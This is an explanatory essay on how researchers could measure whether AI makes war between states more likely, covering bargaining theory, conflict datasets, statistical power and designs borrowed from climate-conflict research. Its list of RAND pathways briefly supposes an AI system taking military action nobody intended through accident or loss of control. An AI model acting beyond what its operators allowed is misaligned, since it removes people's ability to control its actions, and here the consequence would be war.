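# Estimating AI's effect on the likelihood of conflict between states

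## What it means to say that AI makes war more likely

Wars between states are rare, and scholars usually explain them by disputed territory, alliances, the balance of military power and leaders' judgement. In recent years some have asked whether artificial intelligence (AI) should be counted among these causes. Armed forces use AI to sift intelligence, plan operations and guide weapons, and China and the United States are investing heavily in it. A common worry is that AI amplifies existing tensions. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) argues that current systems could set off a nuclear war by magnifying human blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information in a crisis.

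The claim that AI makes war more likely can't be tested as it stands, because it doesn't specify a comparison. A testable version is a counterfactual, a statement about how things would have gone had one circumstance been different. The claim is then that a conflict between two states is more likely to start in a given year than it would have been if they had had less AI that year. If P(a) is the probability that a conflict starts when the pair has AI level a, the claim is that P(high) is greater than P(low).

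"Less AI" can mean less for one state or less for both. Taking AI away from one state changes who would win a war, while taking it from both may change only how fast or how costly the war would be. "The same states" means states that are the same in everything AI did not itself alter. If AI puts people out of work and the unrest pushes a government toward war, that unrest is part of AI's effect, and a study that holds it constant will miss that part.

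Economists had to define a similar claim about climate and conflict before they could measure the effect. *Climate and Conflict* (Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, 2014), a review of 55 studies, compares climate's effect on conflict to rain's effect on car accidents. Almost every crash results from a driver's mistake or a mechanical fault, but heavy rain makes a critical mistake more likely or lets a small one grow, as when one car fishtails and causes others to crash. With perfect drivers and perfect cars, rain would cause no accidents, and some cars crash even on dry roads. Rain is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for any particular accident, yet accident rates rise when it rains.

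An incident in spring 2026 fits the analogy well. During the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). According to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command had produced the report with a large language model, and the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Shortly before the operation, officials discovered that the report was false (Mehta, 2026, *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*).

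This incident alone cannot show whether AI raised the risk of war. Analysts wrote false reports long before language models existed, the ship set off alarms partly because a war was already under way, and a boarding might not have led to fighting with China. Judging AI's effect would require comparing the rate of such errors with and without the software, and counting the errors it prevented, which do not make the news.

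### The vocabulary of causal inference

Nobody can observe the same pair of states in the same year with less AI, so researchers have to find a substitute for that observation. They usually work with *pair-years*, each of which is one pair of states observed for one year. For each pair-year, they record whether a conflict began (its *onset*) and the value of an *exposure variable*, which measures how strongly a country or pair is affected by the suspected cause.

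Burke and colleagues describe an ideal experiment for climate, which would take two identical societies, change the climate of one and watch what happens. The nearest substitute is a *natural experiment*, in which an event outside the states' control changes the exposure of some states but not others. Without one, a *confounder*, something that affects both exposure and conflict, can produce a misleading link between them. Rivalry is the obvious confounder here. States that expect to fight buy military AI for that reason, so heavy buyers would see more conflict than light buyers even if the AI had no effect. Burke and colleagues distrust such comparisons across countries so much that they draw no causal conclusions from them.

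An *identification strategy* is the argument for why a comparison shows causation rather than just association. Some strategies use an *instrument*, which is something that changes the suspected cause and is assumed to affect the outcome only through that change. For example, a fire at a chip factory could serve as an instrument if it delays military AI in the countries that buy from the factory. The assumption that the fire affects conflict only through AI is the *exclusion restriction*, and it fails if the factory also made chips for missiles.

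### General and amplifying effects

AI could have a general effect, raising the risk of conflict for every pair of states, or an amplifying effect, raising it more where a dispute already exists. Most of the public argument concerns amplification, but the term is ambiguous about scale.

Suppose a friendly pair of states has a 1 in 10,000 chance of conflict in a year, a hostile pair has a 1 in 100 chance, and AI raises both chances by a fifth. The relative effect is general because it is the same for both pairs, but the absolute effect is a hundred times larger for the hostile pair, at 1 added chance in 500 compared with 1 in 50,000. A researcher would therefore find amplification when measuring added conflicts but not when measuring percentage changes in the same data. The stronger claim of amplification is that the percentage increase is also larger for the hostile pair. Testing it requires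 a measure of hostility from before AI arrived, since AI may have caused hostility measured later.

Hsiang and Burke (2025), in *Attributing excess conflict risk in Syria to anthropogenic climate change*, make a calculation of this kind, estimating how much human-caused climate change added to Syria's risk of civil war through the drought of 2007–10. Winter rainfall had dropped 2.48 standard deviations (a unit of normal year-to-year variation) below its historical mean, and earlier research attributed 1.08 of those to human activity. In pooled studies from around the world, drought raised conflict risk by about 3.5% per standard deviation. Multiplying 1.08 by 3.5% gives 3.8%, and after allowing for the uncertainty in both numbers, they settled on roughly 3.6%, with a 90% interval from 1.1% to 7.3%. This is a relative increase in Syria's existing risk, which they think was high.

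Hsiang and Burke compared the Syrian drought with the same drought without its human-made part, not with good rains. An estimate for AI should likewise compare a tense pair of states with an equally tense pair that has less AI, never with a calm pair. The drought calculation also needed an estimate of how sensitive conflict is to drought, which came from a pooled analysis of 17 earlier studies. Nothing comparable exists for AI. Even for Syria, Hsiang and Burke had to assume that the country responds like an average population.

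*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) models how AI could amplify the risk that smaller wars grow into wars between great powers. The model multiplies four terms: the rate of smaller wars, the chance that great powers join on opposing sides, the chance that this leads to escalation, and the chance that de-escalation fails. Kempkey and colleagues argue that AI mostly opens no new route to great-power war, but raises the pressure at existing steps and weakens the mechanisms that used to contain it. Because the terms multiply, modest changes compound. If AI raised each of the last three by a tenth, the total risk from this route would rise by a third, but if there were no smaller wars, it would be zero. These percentages are only for illustration, since Kempkey and colleagues judge the direction of each change and decline to judge its size. They make an exception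 for smaller wars that serve as testing grounds for military AI and so speed up an arms race. In that case AI creates the pathway, and the arms race can reach pairs of states that had no prior quarrel.

### Channels from AI to war

Most political scientists who study why AI might change the risk of war start from the bargaining theory of war. War destroys things that both sides value, so two states that agreed on how a war would end could both do better by settling first, yet states still fight. Say two states contest territory worth 100. State A would win a war half the time, and fighting would cost each side 10. Each then expects 40 from war, so any split that gives A between 40 and 60 leaves both better off than fighting. In general, if p is A's chance of winning and costs are measured as shares of the prize, A's share in an acceptable split runs from p minus A's costs to p plus B's costs.

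James Fearon's 1995 paper "Rationalist Explanations for War" gave two main reasons why rational states might fail to settle a dispute without war. Each has private information about its strength and resolve and a motive to misrepresent it, and neither can bind itself to keep a bargain later. In the forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, OscarD (2025) applies both reasons to AI and thinks the second is the larger danger as one state approaches superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

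**Private information.** Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100, and war would cost each of them 10. If A thinks it has a 60% chance of winning and B thinks A's chance is only 40%, A will accept no less than 50 and B will yield no more than 50. A deal is just possible, but any more optimism on either side would rule it out. In general, a peaceful split exists as long as the gap between the two estimates is no greater than the combined costs of war. Military AI may widen that gap. Lindsay (2024) points out in *The More Dismal Science* that many military uses of AI depend on stealth and surprise, so a state cannot show what it has without helping its rival to counter it. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* adds that new technology can cause overconfidence by feeding theories of quick victory, as with Germany's railways in 1914 and American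 precision weapons in Iraq in 2003. These cases are suggestive, but they are all wars, and without cases in which leaders acquired a new technology and stayed at peace, nobody can tell whether technology raised the odds.

AI could make war more likely by lowering the costs of fighting. If robots replace soldiers and each side's costs fall from 10 to 2, the largest gap between the two sides' estimates of how a war would go that peace can survive shrinks from 20 to 4. Misjudgments that were once harmless then become dangerous. But Lindsay notes that AI also makes it easier to destroy the other side's forces, which raises costs, and that drones in Ukraine have been used in a war of attrition. It is therefore unclear whether AI's effect on costs makes war more or less likely.

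**Shifting power.** Suppose B expects A's AI to raise A's chance of winning a war from 50% to 90% within a few years. Any later settlement would leave B with at most 20, while a war now is worth 40 to B. A can promise not to exploit its advantage, but nothing enforces the promise, so B has a reason to attack first unless A can compensate it today. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models this as a game in which A privately knows whether it would abuse a decisive advantage and tries to prove its good intentions through costly signals, such as limiting its own future actions. If the signals fail, B may attack even if A is harmless.

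AI could make war more likely by speeding up decisions, because bargaining takes time. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the concern that fast autonomous weapons could cause unintended escalation and leave states less able to signal commitment in a crisis. CSIS also objects that such arguments had not gone beyond literature reviews, imagined scenarios and illustrative wargames. Simulations can provide limited evidence on this concern.

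### Reasons to expect less war

In the same model, AI can also make war less likely. If it gives each side a better picture of the other, their estimates of who would win move closer together and a deal becomes easier to find. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period of ambiguity before artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) arrives. Once it exists, Kreps expects better prediction and fewer misunderstandings, and so argues that a faster, more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed makes companies and governments cut corners. Their disagreement depends on whether competitors will be open with each other while they race, which seems to me the weakest part of Kreps's case.

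A clearer military balance could also prevent war by prompting concessions. Lindsay argues that if both sides know AI has made one of them stronger, the weaker one should give ground instead of fighting. This makes war less likely but successful coercion more likely. Counting only wars would make this look like an improvement, even if a state lost territory.

Deterrence is the third reason for optimism. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. A threat that a leader might not carry out is more credible if a machine will carry it out. But a machine may also act on a false alarm. Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues more narrowly that AI will not give any state a reliable disarming strike or a perfect defence against a nuclear rival, because nobody can test either in the real world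 and the defender has decoys and other delivery routes. If Fearon is right, there is a limit to how much AI can affect the likelihood of war between nuclear-armed states. But leaders act on what they believe, as Karl Mueller's chapter points out, so fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if the strike is impossible.

Lindsay concludes that theory alone cannot settle the direction of the net effect, since AI touches power, costs, demands and uncertainty all at once.

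### Six pathways and a sceptical verdict

Four researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, have nonetheless offered a judgement. Zachary Burdette, Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak examined six pathways in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article, "Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't":

- AI gives a state a large military or economic advantage, and its leaders see an opening for aggression.
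- Leaders fear that a rival will gain such an advantage and attack to prevent it.
- AI cuts the human and material cost of war, so aggression looks easier.
- Economic and social upheaval tempts leaders to deflect anger abroad.
- An AI system takes a military action nobody intended, through accident or loss of control.
- AI advisers give leaders wrong or very hawkish advice.

They judge these scenarios unlikely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders tend to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions and human oversight limit the damage from errors. Kempkey and colleagues would dispute how well those restraints will hold, since they argue that AI weakens them, for instance by shortening the time leaders have to decide.

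The RAND conclusion is still compatible with a sizeable effect, because AI could make war more likely even if it probably won't cause the next big war. If AI raised two states' yearly chance of war with each other from 0.5% to 0.6%, the risk would grow by a fifth, but war would remain very unlikely.

### Different exposures, different delays

Each channel needs its own exposure variable, and its effect would show up in the data at a different time. The delays below are inferred from the mechanisms, and nobody has estimated them.

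| Channel | What to measure | When conflict would respond |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | Military AI that each side hides from the other | After deployment, until events reveal the balance |
| Shifting power | Expected future gap in AI between the two states | Before the AI exists |
| Cheaper fighting | Autonomous weapons in service | Years, as forces buy and learn to use them |
| Faster decisions | AI in warning and command systems on both sides | Hours or days, and only in a crisis |
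| Bad advice or false reports | Use of AI by analysts and leaders' staff | Days or weeks |
| Social upheaval | Share of jobs that AI disrupts | Years |
| Better intelligence (lowers risk) | AI that improves each side's view of the other | Gradual, as estimates converge |

When AI is expected to shift the balance of power, its effect on war is hard to measure. A state may start a preventive war because it expects AI to strengthen a rival, so the war comes before the AI is in service. A study that records AI in service and looks for conflict in later years would miss this effect. It might even count the attacked state as having little AI and much conflict, which would make AI appear to reduce the risk of war.

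The measures can also give opposite results for the same pair of states. Two states with equally advanced AI face little risk from a shift in power between them, but the greatest risk from their automated systems reacting to each other. A single index of "AI adoption" would give that pair the same score for both channels. If one channel raised the risk of war and another lowered it, the index could show no effect even though each channel had one.

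## Counting conflicts between states, and how few there are

To measure AI's effect on the start of conflicts, a researcher needs a list of when conflicts started. Scholars maintain several, which differ mainly in how much violence an event must involve to count. Strict lists contain so few events that chance can hide even a large effect. Looser lists contain many more, but most of the additions are brief incidents that never came close to war.

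### Four lists of conflicts

The standard list of wars comes from Correlates of War, an academic project that has catalogued wars back to 1816. The project's *Inter-State Wars Codebook* (2023) defines a war between states as sustained combat between organised armed forces that kills at least 1,000 combatants within twelve months. The list, posted in March 2011 (*COW War Data, 1816*), contains 95 such wars, about one every two years, and stops in 2007. A companion file that splits each war into pairs of states, the form most studies need, stops in 2010, so both files end before armed forces adopted modern AI.

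Even wars this large are hard to code. In *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007*, Stam, Reiter and Horowitz (2014) rechecked the list against the project's own criteria and found that more than 30% of the 95 wars needed at least one correction to whether the war happened, who took part, who started it or how it ended. A mistake about who took part can assign an onset to the wrong pair of states. According to the *cow_war_inter* documentation for peacesciencer, a software package that conflict researchers use, the recorded deaths in ten wars add up to exactly 1,000 or 1,001. Coders probably entered the minimum where they did not know the true toll, and if those ten wars fell short of it, the list would lose about a tenth of its events.

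The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), at Uppsala University in Sweden, uses a much lower threshold. The *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson 2026) defines an armed conflict as a contest over government or territory in which fighting between two parties, at least one of them a state, causes at least 25 battle deaths in a calendar year. The conflict is interstate if both parties are states, and it counts as a war in any year with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Because deaths are counted by calendar year, fighting that causes 30 battle deaths between June and September qualifies, but the same number spread from November to February may fall below the threshold in both years.

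The Uppsala data run from 1946 to 2025, and the 2025 figures came out in June 2026. UCDP also releases provisional data on individual violent events every month, with a delay of no more than a month. No other list described here covers the years since large language models came into wide use.

Correlates of War also keeps a list of militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. The list, *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, covers 1816 to 2014. According to *Militarized Interstate Disputes (MIDs)*, a Game Theory 101 lecture on the data, there were 2,586 disputes between 1816 and 2010, or about 13 a year, and the vast majority lasted no more than a few days. The yearly number has risen over time, though the number per state has not. Correlates of War counts about 300 disputes for 1993–2001, or 33 a year.

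Researchers disagree about the quality of these data. Gibler, Miller and Little, in *Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data*, changed more than 72% of the original data to fit the project's own rules and suggested removing 373 disputes, almost 15% of the total. Gibler and Miller later released a rival dataset, and *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation (MIC) Codebook* (2023) gives an example of the problem. The original data contain a dispute between Germany and Belgium from November 1939 to May 1940, but they also date Belgium's part in the Second World War from August 1939, so they count the same incidents twice. When scholars questioned nearly 150 disputes from before 2007, Correlates of War changed 74 and attributed most of the other complaints to misreadings of its rules.

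The fourth list covers crises. *Version 16* of the International Crisis Behavior Project's list, whose codebook dates from 2025, contains 512 crises from 1918 to 2021, about five a year. The project, now based partly at Duke University, defines a crisis by what leaders perceive: a threat to their values, time pressure and a heightened chance of fighting. One state can therefore be in a crisis while its adversary is not, and researchers found 109 such cases between 1918 and 1994. The definition also makes the list useful for studying AI that misinforms leaders, because a false warning that alarmed a government could produce a crisis even if nobody fired.

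If the United States had boarded the Chinese ship in spring 2026 based on a false AI-written report, the boarding would probably have counted as a militarized dispute, but it would not have entered the Uppsala data without 25 deaths. Because officials caught the mistake in time, the incident will probably appear on none of the lists, and a study that relies on them will leave out near misses like this one.

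| List | What counts | Years covered | Delay | Events per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlates of War, wars | 1,000 combatant deaths in twelve months | 1816–2007 | No later years added since 2011 | 0.5 new wars |
| UCDP, interstate conflicts | 25 battle deaths in a calendar year | 1946–2025 | About five months; one month for provisional events | 2 active in 2023, 8 in 2025 |
| Correlates of War, militarized disputes | Threat, display or use of force | 1816–2014 | Twelve years behind in 2026 | 13 over the long run, 33 in 1993–2001 |
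| International Crisis Behavior, crises | Leaders perceive a threat, time pressure and a risk of fighting | 1918–2021 | About four years | 5 |

### The rise from two conflicts to eight

The number of interstate conflicts has recently risen fast. The Uppsala University's *UCDP* announcement of the 2025 figures reports that the number doubled two years in a row, from two in 2023 to eight in 2025, the most since the data begin in 1946. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, gives the figure for 2024 as four. The eight conflicts of 2025, as Bartlett (2026), in *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII*, lists them, were:

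- Russia and Ukraine
- Iran and Israel
- India and Pakistan
- Thailand and Cambodia
- Afghanistan and Pakistan
- Israel and Syria
- Israel and Yemen
- the United States and Britain against Yemen's Houthis, in the Red Sea and the Gulf of Aden

*Global trends in armed conflict* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), instead counts three interstate conflicts in 2024 and six in 2025. Both lists include the first five conflicts above, but SIPRI adds the fighting between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Rwanda, and leaves out Israel's conflicts with Syria and Yemen and the one in the Red Sea. The lists probably differ on Yemen because Pettersson treats whoever controls a state's capital as its government, and the Houthis hold Sana'a. Both counts doubled from 2024 to 2025, so the rise does not depend on the choice of list, but with so few events, switching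 lists could easily change a study's result.

These figures count every conflict in which the fighting passed the threshold that year, whether or not it began that year. Russia and Ukraine were already at war in 2024, and Pettersson dates the Red Sea conflict to 2024–25. Since only four conflicts were active in 2024, between two and four of the eight active in 2025 must have carried over, and the other four to six began or restarted in 2025. A study of whether AI starts wars should count only those, because counting a long war again every year would mix what started it with what keeps it going.

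Restarts are also hard to count, because the Uppsala data treat two bouts of fighting over the same issue as one conflict, however many years separate them. Renewed fighting between India and Pakistan over Kashmir, for example, never counts as a new conflict. Öberg, Dale and Yilmaz (2024), in *UCDP Onset Dataset Codebook*, therefore mark restarts after gaps of 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20 years, and let researchers choose which gap to use. They also offer a file organised by country, which allows each country only one onset a year. Pakistan fought both India and Afghanistan in 2025, so if both were restarts, that file would miss one of them. Researchers should make these choices before seeing their results, because each can change the number of onsets by a large fraction.

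Rustad notes that several dormant border conflicts turned violent. When Bartlett asked whether wars had become worse under the Trump administration, Pettersson answered that the data could not establish a direct causal link between specific US policies and the increase. The data can't establish that AI caused the increase either, because much else changed in the same years.

### Starting a war and fighting one

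AI's role is easier to see once a war is under way. In the 2026 war with Iran, the US military used the Maven Smart System, which analyses satellite and radar images, recommends targets and ranks courses of action before an officer decides whether to strike. According to Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, US forces carried out 900 strikes in the first twelve hours. The head of US Central Command said that AI had shortened some work from hours or days to seconds.

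This evidence concerns how the United States fought the war and is of little use in explaining why the war began. To show that the software affected the decision to go to war, we would need evidence that leaders would have decided differently without it, for instance because they would have expected a longer and costlier campaign. A count of strikes cannot show this, though records of the decision might.

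Confusing the onset of war with its conduct can also reverse cause and effect. Vision of Humanity reports that drone strikes worldwide rose from 364 in 2018 to more than 42,000 in 2025, and that the war between Russia and Ukraine accounts for about four in five strikes since 2018. A researcher who used drone strikes to measure AI exposure would find a very strong link with war, because war produced the strikes.

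Even a careful study of onset can mistake changes in conduct for changes in onset, because most lists use a death threshold. Suppose a border clash would kill 15 people without AI, but AI-guided drones raise the toll to 30. The Uppsala data would record a conflict only if the drones were used, even though the clash broke out either way. AI could also keep conflicts out of the data if machines fought in place of soldiers and fewer than 25 people died. Data on militarized disputes have less of this problem because they count a use of force whatever the death toll. Gibler and Miller also give a minimum and maximum number of military deaths for each confrontation, so researchers can check whether a result depends on the threshold.

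Counting deaths instead of conflicts does not solve the problem of having few wars to study, because any estimate of AI's effect on deaths would rest on one or two of them. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, shows how much wars differ in size. The smallest on the Correlates of War list killed 1,000 people in battle and the largest, the Second World War, killed 16.6 million. Above about 7,000 deaths, war sizes fit a power law, a distribution in which very large events are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Clauset's estimate of its shape implies that the average size would never settle on a stable value, however many wars one observed. In 2025 the war between Russia and Ukraine alone caused about 62% of all battle deaths in the world.

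### The long peace and the play of chance

Clauset used the Correlates of War list to examine whether the relative peace among states since the Second World War reflects a real change or just luck. The list's 95 wars from 1823 to 2003 began 1.91 years apart on average. Their timing was consistent with a Poisson process, in which a new war is equally likely every year, whatever happened the year before.

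The case for a real change rests on large wars, which Clauset defined as the largest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths each. There were 19 between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, but only five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. The rate appears to have halved.

To see whether luck could explain the small number of large wars since 1945, Clauset simulated many alternative histories. He kept the real starting date of each war but drew its size at random from the real sizes, in the same way before and after 1945. The chance of finding a stretch of 64 years with five or fewer large wars was still 62%.

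Clauset then ran the simulation forward, with new wars at the historical rate, and found that the post-war pattern would have to continue for about another 100 years before chance became an unlikely explanation. Even if no large war had occurred anywhere after 2003, the wait would have been only a few decades shorter. In an interview with Nautilus, *Why our postwar long peace is fragile*, Clauset gave a range of 100 to 140 years and said that a model with information on who fought, where and why might shorten it somewhat.

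So a halving that lasted for more than 60 years did not stand out from chance. If AI doubled the rate of large wars, it might take decades to detect the change in the world total. Clauset's result rules out only a dramatic change after 1945, and increases in some regions may have cancelled decreases in others. A flat total after the arrival of AI could likewise result from effects that cancel out.

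Clauset also warns against dividing the number of wars by the number of pairs of states, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of states. Fifty states make 1,225 pairs, while 195 make 18,915. If the number of wars each year stayed the same, the rate per pair would fall by more than 90% as the number of states grew from 50 to 195. Studies of pair-years have to allow for this, because otherwise the creation of new states, most of which are unlikely ever to fight each other, may look like a move toward peace.

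### How long a study would have to run

A simple calculation shows how much data a study of AI's effect on conflict would need. *Statistical power* is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and accept a 5% risk of reporting an effect, in either direction, when none exists.

Suppose wars start at a known average rate, and AI multiplies that rate by *r*, the risk ratio. Let *N* be the number of wars one would expect over the study period without AI, so that one would expect *rN* with it. If wars start independently, the actual number varies by chance around the expected one. The square root of such a number has a standard deviation of about one half, whatever the size of *N*, which makes square roots convenient to compare. The expected gap between them is √*N*(√*r* − 1), or 2√*N*(√*r* − 1) standard deviations. To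 reach 5% significance with 80% power, the gap must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard deviations. Solving for *N* gives:

*N* = (1.40 / (√*r* − 1))²

Clauset's 95 wars in 181 years average 0.525 a year. If AI doubled that rate, a study would need about 11 expected wars, or 22 years, to detect the change. Detecting a 25% rise would take about 141 expected wars, or 270 years. Burke and colleagues' climate review found that each standard deviation increase in temperature raised conflict between groups by 11.3%. If AI had an effect of that size on wars, a study would need about 650 expected wars, or more than 1,200 years.

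| Rise in the rate | Expected events without AI | Wars (0.525 a year) | Crises (4.9 a year) | Militarized disputes (33 a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 11 | 22 years | 2 years | 4 months |
| 25% | 141 | 270 years | 29 years | 4 years |
| 11.3% | 650 | Over 1,200 years | 130 years | 19 years |

Without AI, ten years of data would contain about five wars. By the same formula, a study of those ten years could reliably detect an effect only if AI multiplied the rate of war by about 2.6.

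These figures are optimistic because they treat the historical rate as exact. The rate is an estimate from 95 wars, and chance could easily have made that number 10% higher or lower. Allowing for this adds only about three years to the time needed to detect a doubling, but it makes a 25% rise impossible to detect with 80% power. A longer study wouldn't remove the uncertainty about the past, so the smallest rise it could ever reliably detect would be about 31%. Clauset's period also begins and ends with a war, which inflates the rate slightly. Over the full list, from 1816 to 2007, the same 95 wars average 0.495 a year.

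The calculation also assumes that AI reaches every state at once, so the study compares the world before and after AI. A study could instead compare pairs of states with more AI to pairs with less in the same years. This would better separate AI's effect from other changes over time, but it needs more data. If the two groups were equally prone to war without AI, the study would take four times as long, or nearly 90 years to detect a doubling.

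The assumption that conflicts start independently is reasonable for the historical wars, whose timing fits a Poisson process, but it fits recent conflicts poorly. Israel was a party to three of the eight conflicts of 2025, the Red Sea conflict grew out of the same regional war, and Pakistan was a party to two others. Someone who ignored these links and took two conflicts a year as normal would put the odds of seeing eight or more at about 1 in 900, and might conclude that the world had changed for good. Clustering makes a given number of conflicts less informative, so if it doubled the variance of the yearly count, every waiting time in the table would double.

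### What the milder outcome costs

A study could detect a change sooner by counting militarized disputes instead of wars. At 33 disputes a year, it could detect a 25% rise in about four years and an 11.3% rise in 19. At the long-run average of 13 a year, it would need 11 years for the larger rise and 49 for the smaller. The main drawback is that such a study would not measure the rate of war directly.

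The lists contain about 27 disputes for every war, and AI could change the number of disputes without changing the number of wars. If cheap drones led states to start 25% more disputes, but the share that became wars fell by a fifth, the number of wars would stay the same, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. It would be worse for the researcher if AI left the number of disputes alone but made each one more likely to escalate, because a count of disputes would not show the change. The claim that AI amplifies existing tensions is largely a claim about escalation. A study could follow disputes and measure how many become wars, but it would then be counting wars again and would need as many years of data as before.

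Disputes also cluster more than wars. India and Pakistan were in a confrontation in 51 of the 68 years up to 2014, so a new dispute between them is hardly an independent event. Counting each pair of opponents separately makes the problem worse, because it turns the roughly 300 disputes of 1993–2001 into more than 500, even though a dispute with many participants has only one beginning.

Coding errors also reduce statistical power. Based on Gibler and colleagues' proposed removals, perhaps 15% of the disputes on the list did not happen. If so, and if AI had no effect on these false entries, a true rise of 25% would appear as 21%, and detecting it would take nearly six years instead of four. The errors could also bias the result if they were more common for some states than others, for example where newspapers report every border incident.

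One compromise is to count only disputes in which someone died, using Gibler and Miller's minimum death figures. This removes most threats and shows of force but keeps more events than a list of wars. Gibler and Miller caution that their hostility scale, which runs from threats through displays and uses of force to war, is not a strict ranking, so a study should not treat each step as an equal increase in danger. Their data and the original list both end in 2014, so someone would have to code more than a decade of disputes before a study of AI could use either one.

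## How climate researchers isolate an effect on conflict

Researchers who study how heat and drought affect violence have worked for more than twenty years on how to make fair comparisons, and they now rely on a few designs that a study of AI could borrow. Most of their evidence concerns civil wars, riots and crime, which are far more common than wars between states.

### Comparing a place with itself

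The simplest study would compare hot countries with cool ones. *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict* (Hsiang, Burke and Miguel, 2013) uses Norway and Nigeria to explain why this fails. Nigeria is hotter and has had more civil conflict, but the two countries also differ in culture, history and many things nobody has measured. A researcher can control for income or type of government, but nobody has a full list of the causes of conflict, so no set of controls can make the two countries comparable. Such lasting differences matter a lot. *Modelling armed conflict risk under climate change with machine learning* simulated conflict worldwide from 2000 to 2015 and found that stable background conditions influence the risk most, ahead of unusual weather.

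Researchers therefore compare Nigeria in a hot year with Nigeria in a cooler one. The country's geography and institutions barely change from one year to the next, while its weather changes for reasons that have nothing to do with politics. Most studies use a version of this *panel* equation, which follows many places over many years:

conflict(*i*, *t*) = *β* × climate(*i*, *t*) + *μ*(*i*) + *θ*(*t*) + *ε*(*i*, *t*)

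Here *i* is the place and *t* is the year.

- *μ*(*i*) is the place effect, a constant for each place. It removes everything about the place that stays the same throughout the study, such as its mountains or its colonial past, so Nigeria's high average level of conflict no longer counts as evidence about heat.
- *θ*(*t*) is the year effect, a constant for each year. It removes whatever affected every place equally that year, such as a world recession.
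- *ε*(*i*, *t*) is the error, meaning everything else that made conflict higher or lower in that place and year, from an assassination to a coding mistake.
- *β* is the number the researcher wants: how much conflict changes when the climate variable rises by one unit.

The place and year effects together are known as *fixed effects*. A made-up case with two countries and two years shows how they work:

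| | Conflict risk, year 1 | Conflict risk, year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, 1°C hotter in year 2 | 4% | 7% | +3 points |
| Country B, no change in temperature | 10% | 11% | +1 point |

Country B has more conflict in both years, but the place effects remove that gap. Heat cannot explain the one-point rise in Country B, so that rise goes into the year effect, which covers changes that happened everywhere. Conflict rose by two points more in Country A than in Country B, so *β* is two percentage points per degree.

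The result holds only if nothing else that affects conflict changed in country A at the same time as its weather. That is easy to believe about weather, which no government controls, but much harder to believe about military AI. Fixed effects would remove the influence of a rivalry that never changes, but not of one that flares up and leads governments to buy military AI.

Adding controls does not always help. A study that controls for something the suspected cause changes, such as unrest brought on by AI, misses part of the effect. Such *bad controls* can mislead even when they have no influence on conflict. Suppose heat lowers income, good government raises it, and income does not affect conflict. A hot country with the same income as a cool one probably has a better government, which offsets the heat's effect on income. Comparing the two would then mix the effect of heat with that of good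 government, and if good government reduces conflict, heat would look safer than it is. In other cases, the error could make heat look more dangerous than it is. A study of AI that controlled for military spending would face the same problem if AI changed what states spend.

Estimates of *β* from different studies are hard to compare. A rise of 10 percentage points is a 33% increase if the usual risk of conflict is 30%, but a 1,000% increase if the usual risk is 1%. A change of 1°C is small for one week in an American county, but very large for a whole year across an African country. Burke and colleagues therefore multiply *β* by the standard deviation of the local weather and divide by the average risk of conflict. This gives the percentage rise in conflict for each standard deviation change in the weather.

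### Conflicts that would have happened anyway

A hot year may only bring forward a conflict that was already coming. If rebels who would have attacked next spring attack this summer, this year's count goes up by one and next year's goes down by one, and the heat has added nothing. Researchers check for this *displacement* by adding the previous year's climate, known as a *lag*, to the equation:

conflict(*i*, *t*) = *β*₀ × climate(*i*, *t*) + *β*₁ × climate(*i*, *t* − 1) + *μ*(*i*) + *θ*(*t*) + *ε*(*i*, *t*)

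*β*₀ measures the effect of this year's climate on conflict, and *β*₁ the effect of last year's. If a hot year raises conflict by 10% that year and lowers it by 4% the next, the net effect is the sum, a 6% increase. If the two effects cancel out, the heat changed only the timing of conflict. A study that left out last year's climate would overstate the net effect in both cases, reporting 10% instead of 6% in the first.

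The lag can also be positive. Many growing seasons span two calendar years, so a drought this autumn may ruin next year's harvest, and a farmer who loses one crop has less money to plant the next. A study that omits the lag would then miss part of the effect.

Burke and colleagues pooled the studies that allowed this test and found little displacement in conflict between groups, which includes riots, civil wars and wars. Each standard deviation of extra heat raised such conflict by 11.3% in the same period and by a further 2.8% in the next, although the second figure was not statistically different from zero. Violence between individuals, such as assault and murder, rose by 2.4% at first and fell by 0.23% later, so about a tenth of the extra violence would have happened anyway. For the effect of rainfall on violence between individuals, the share was about a third.

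Burke and colleagues also give 11.3% as the combined effect of current and past heat on conflict between groups, although their separate estimates for the two add up to 14.1%. The two calculations pool somewhat different sets of studies, because some studies published both coefficients but not the data needed to work out the uncertainty of their sum.

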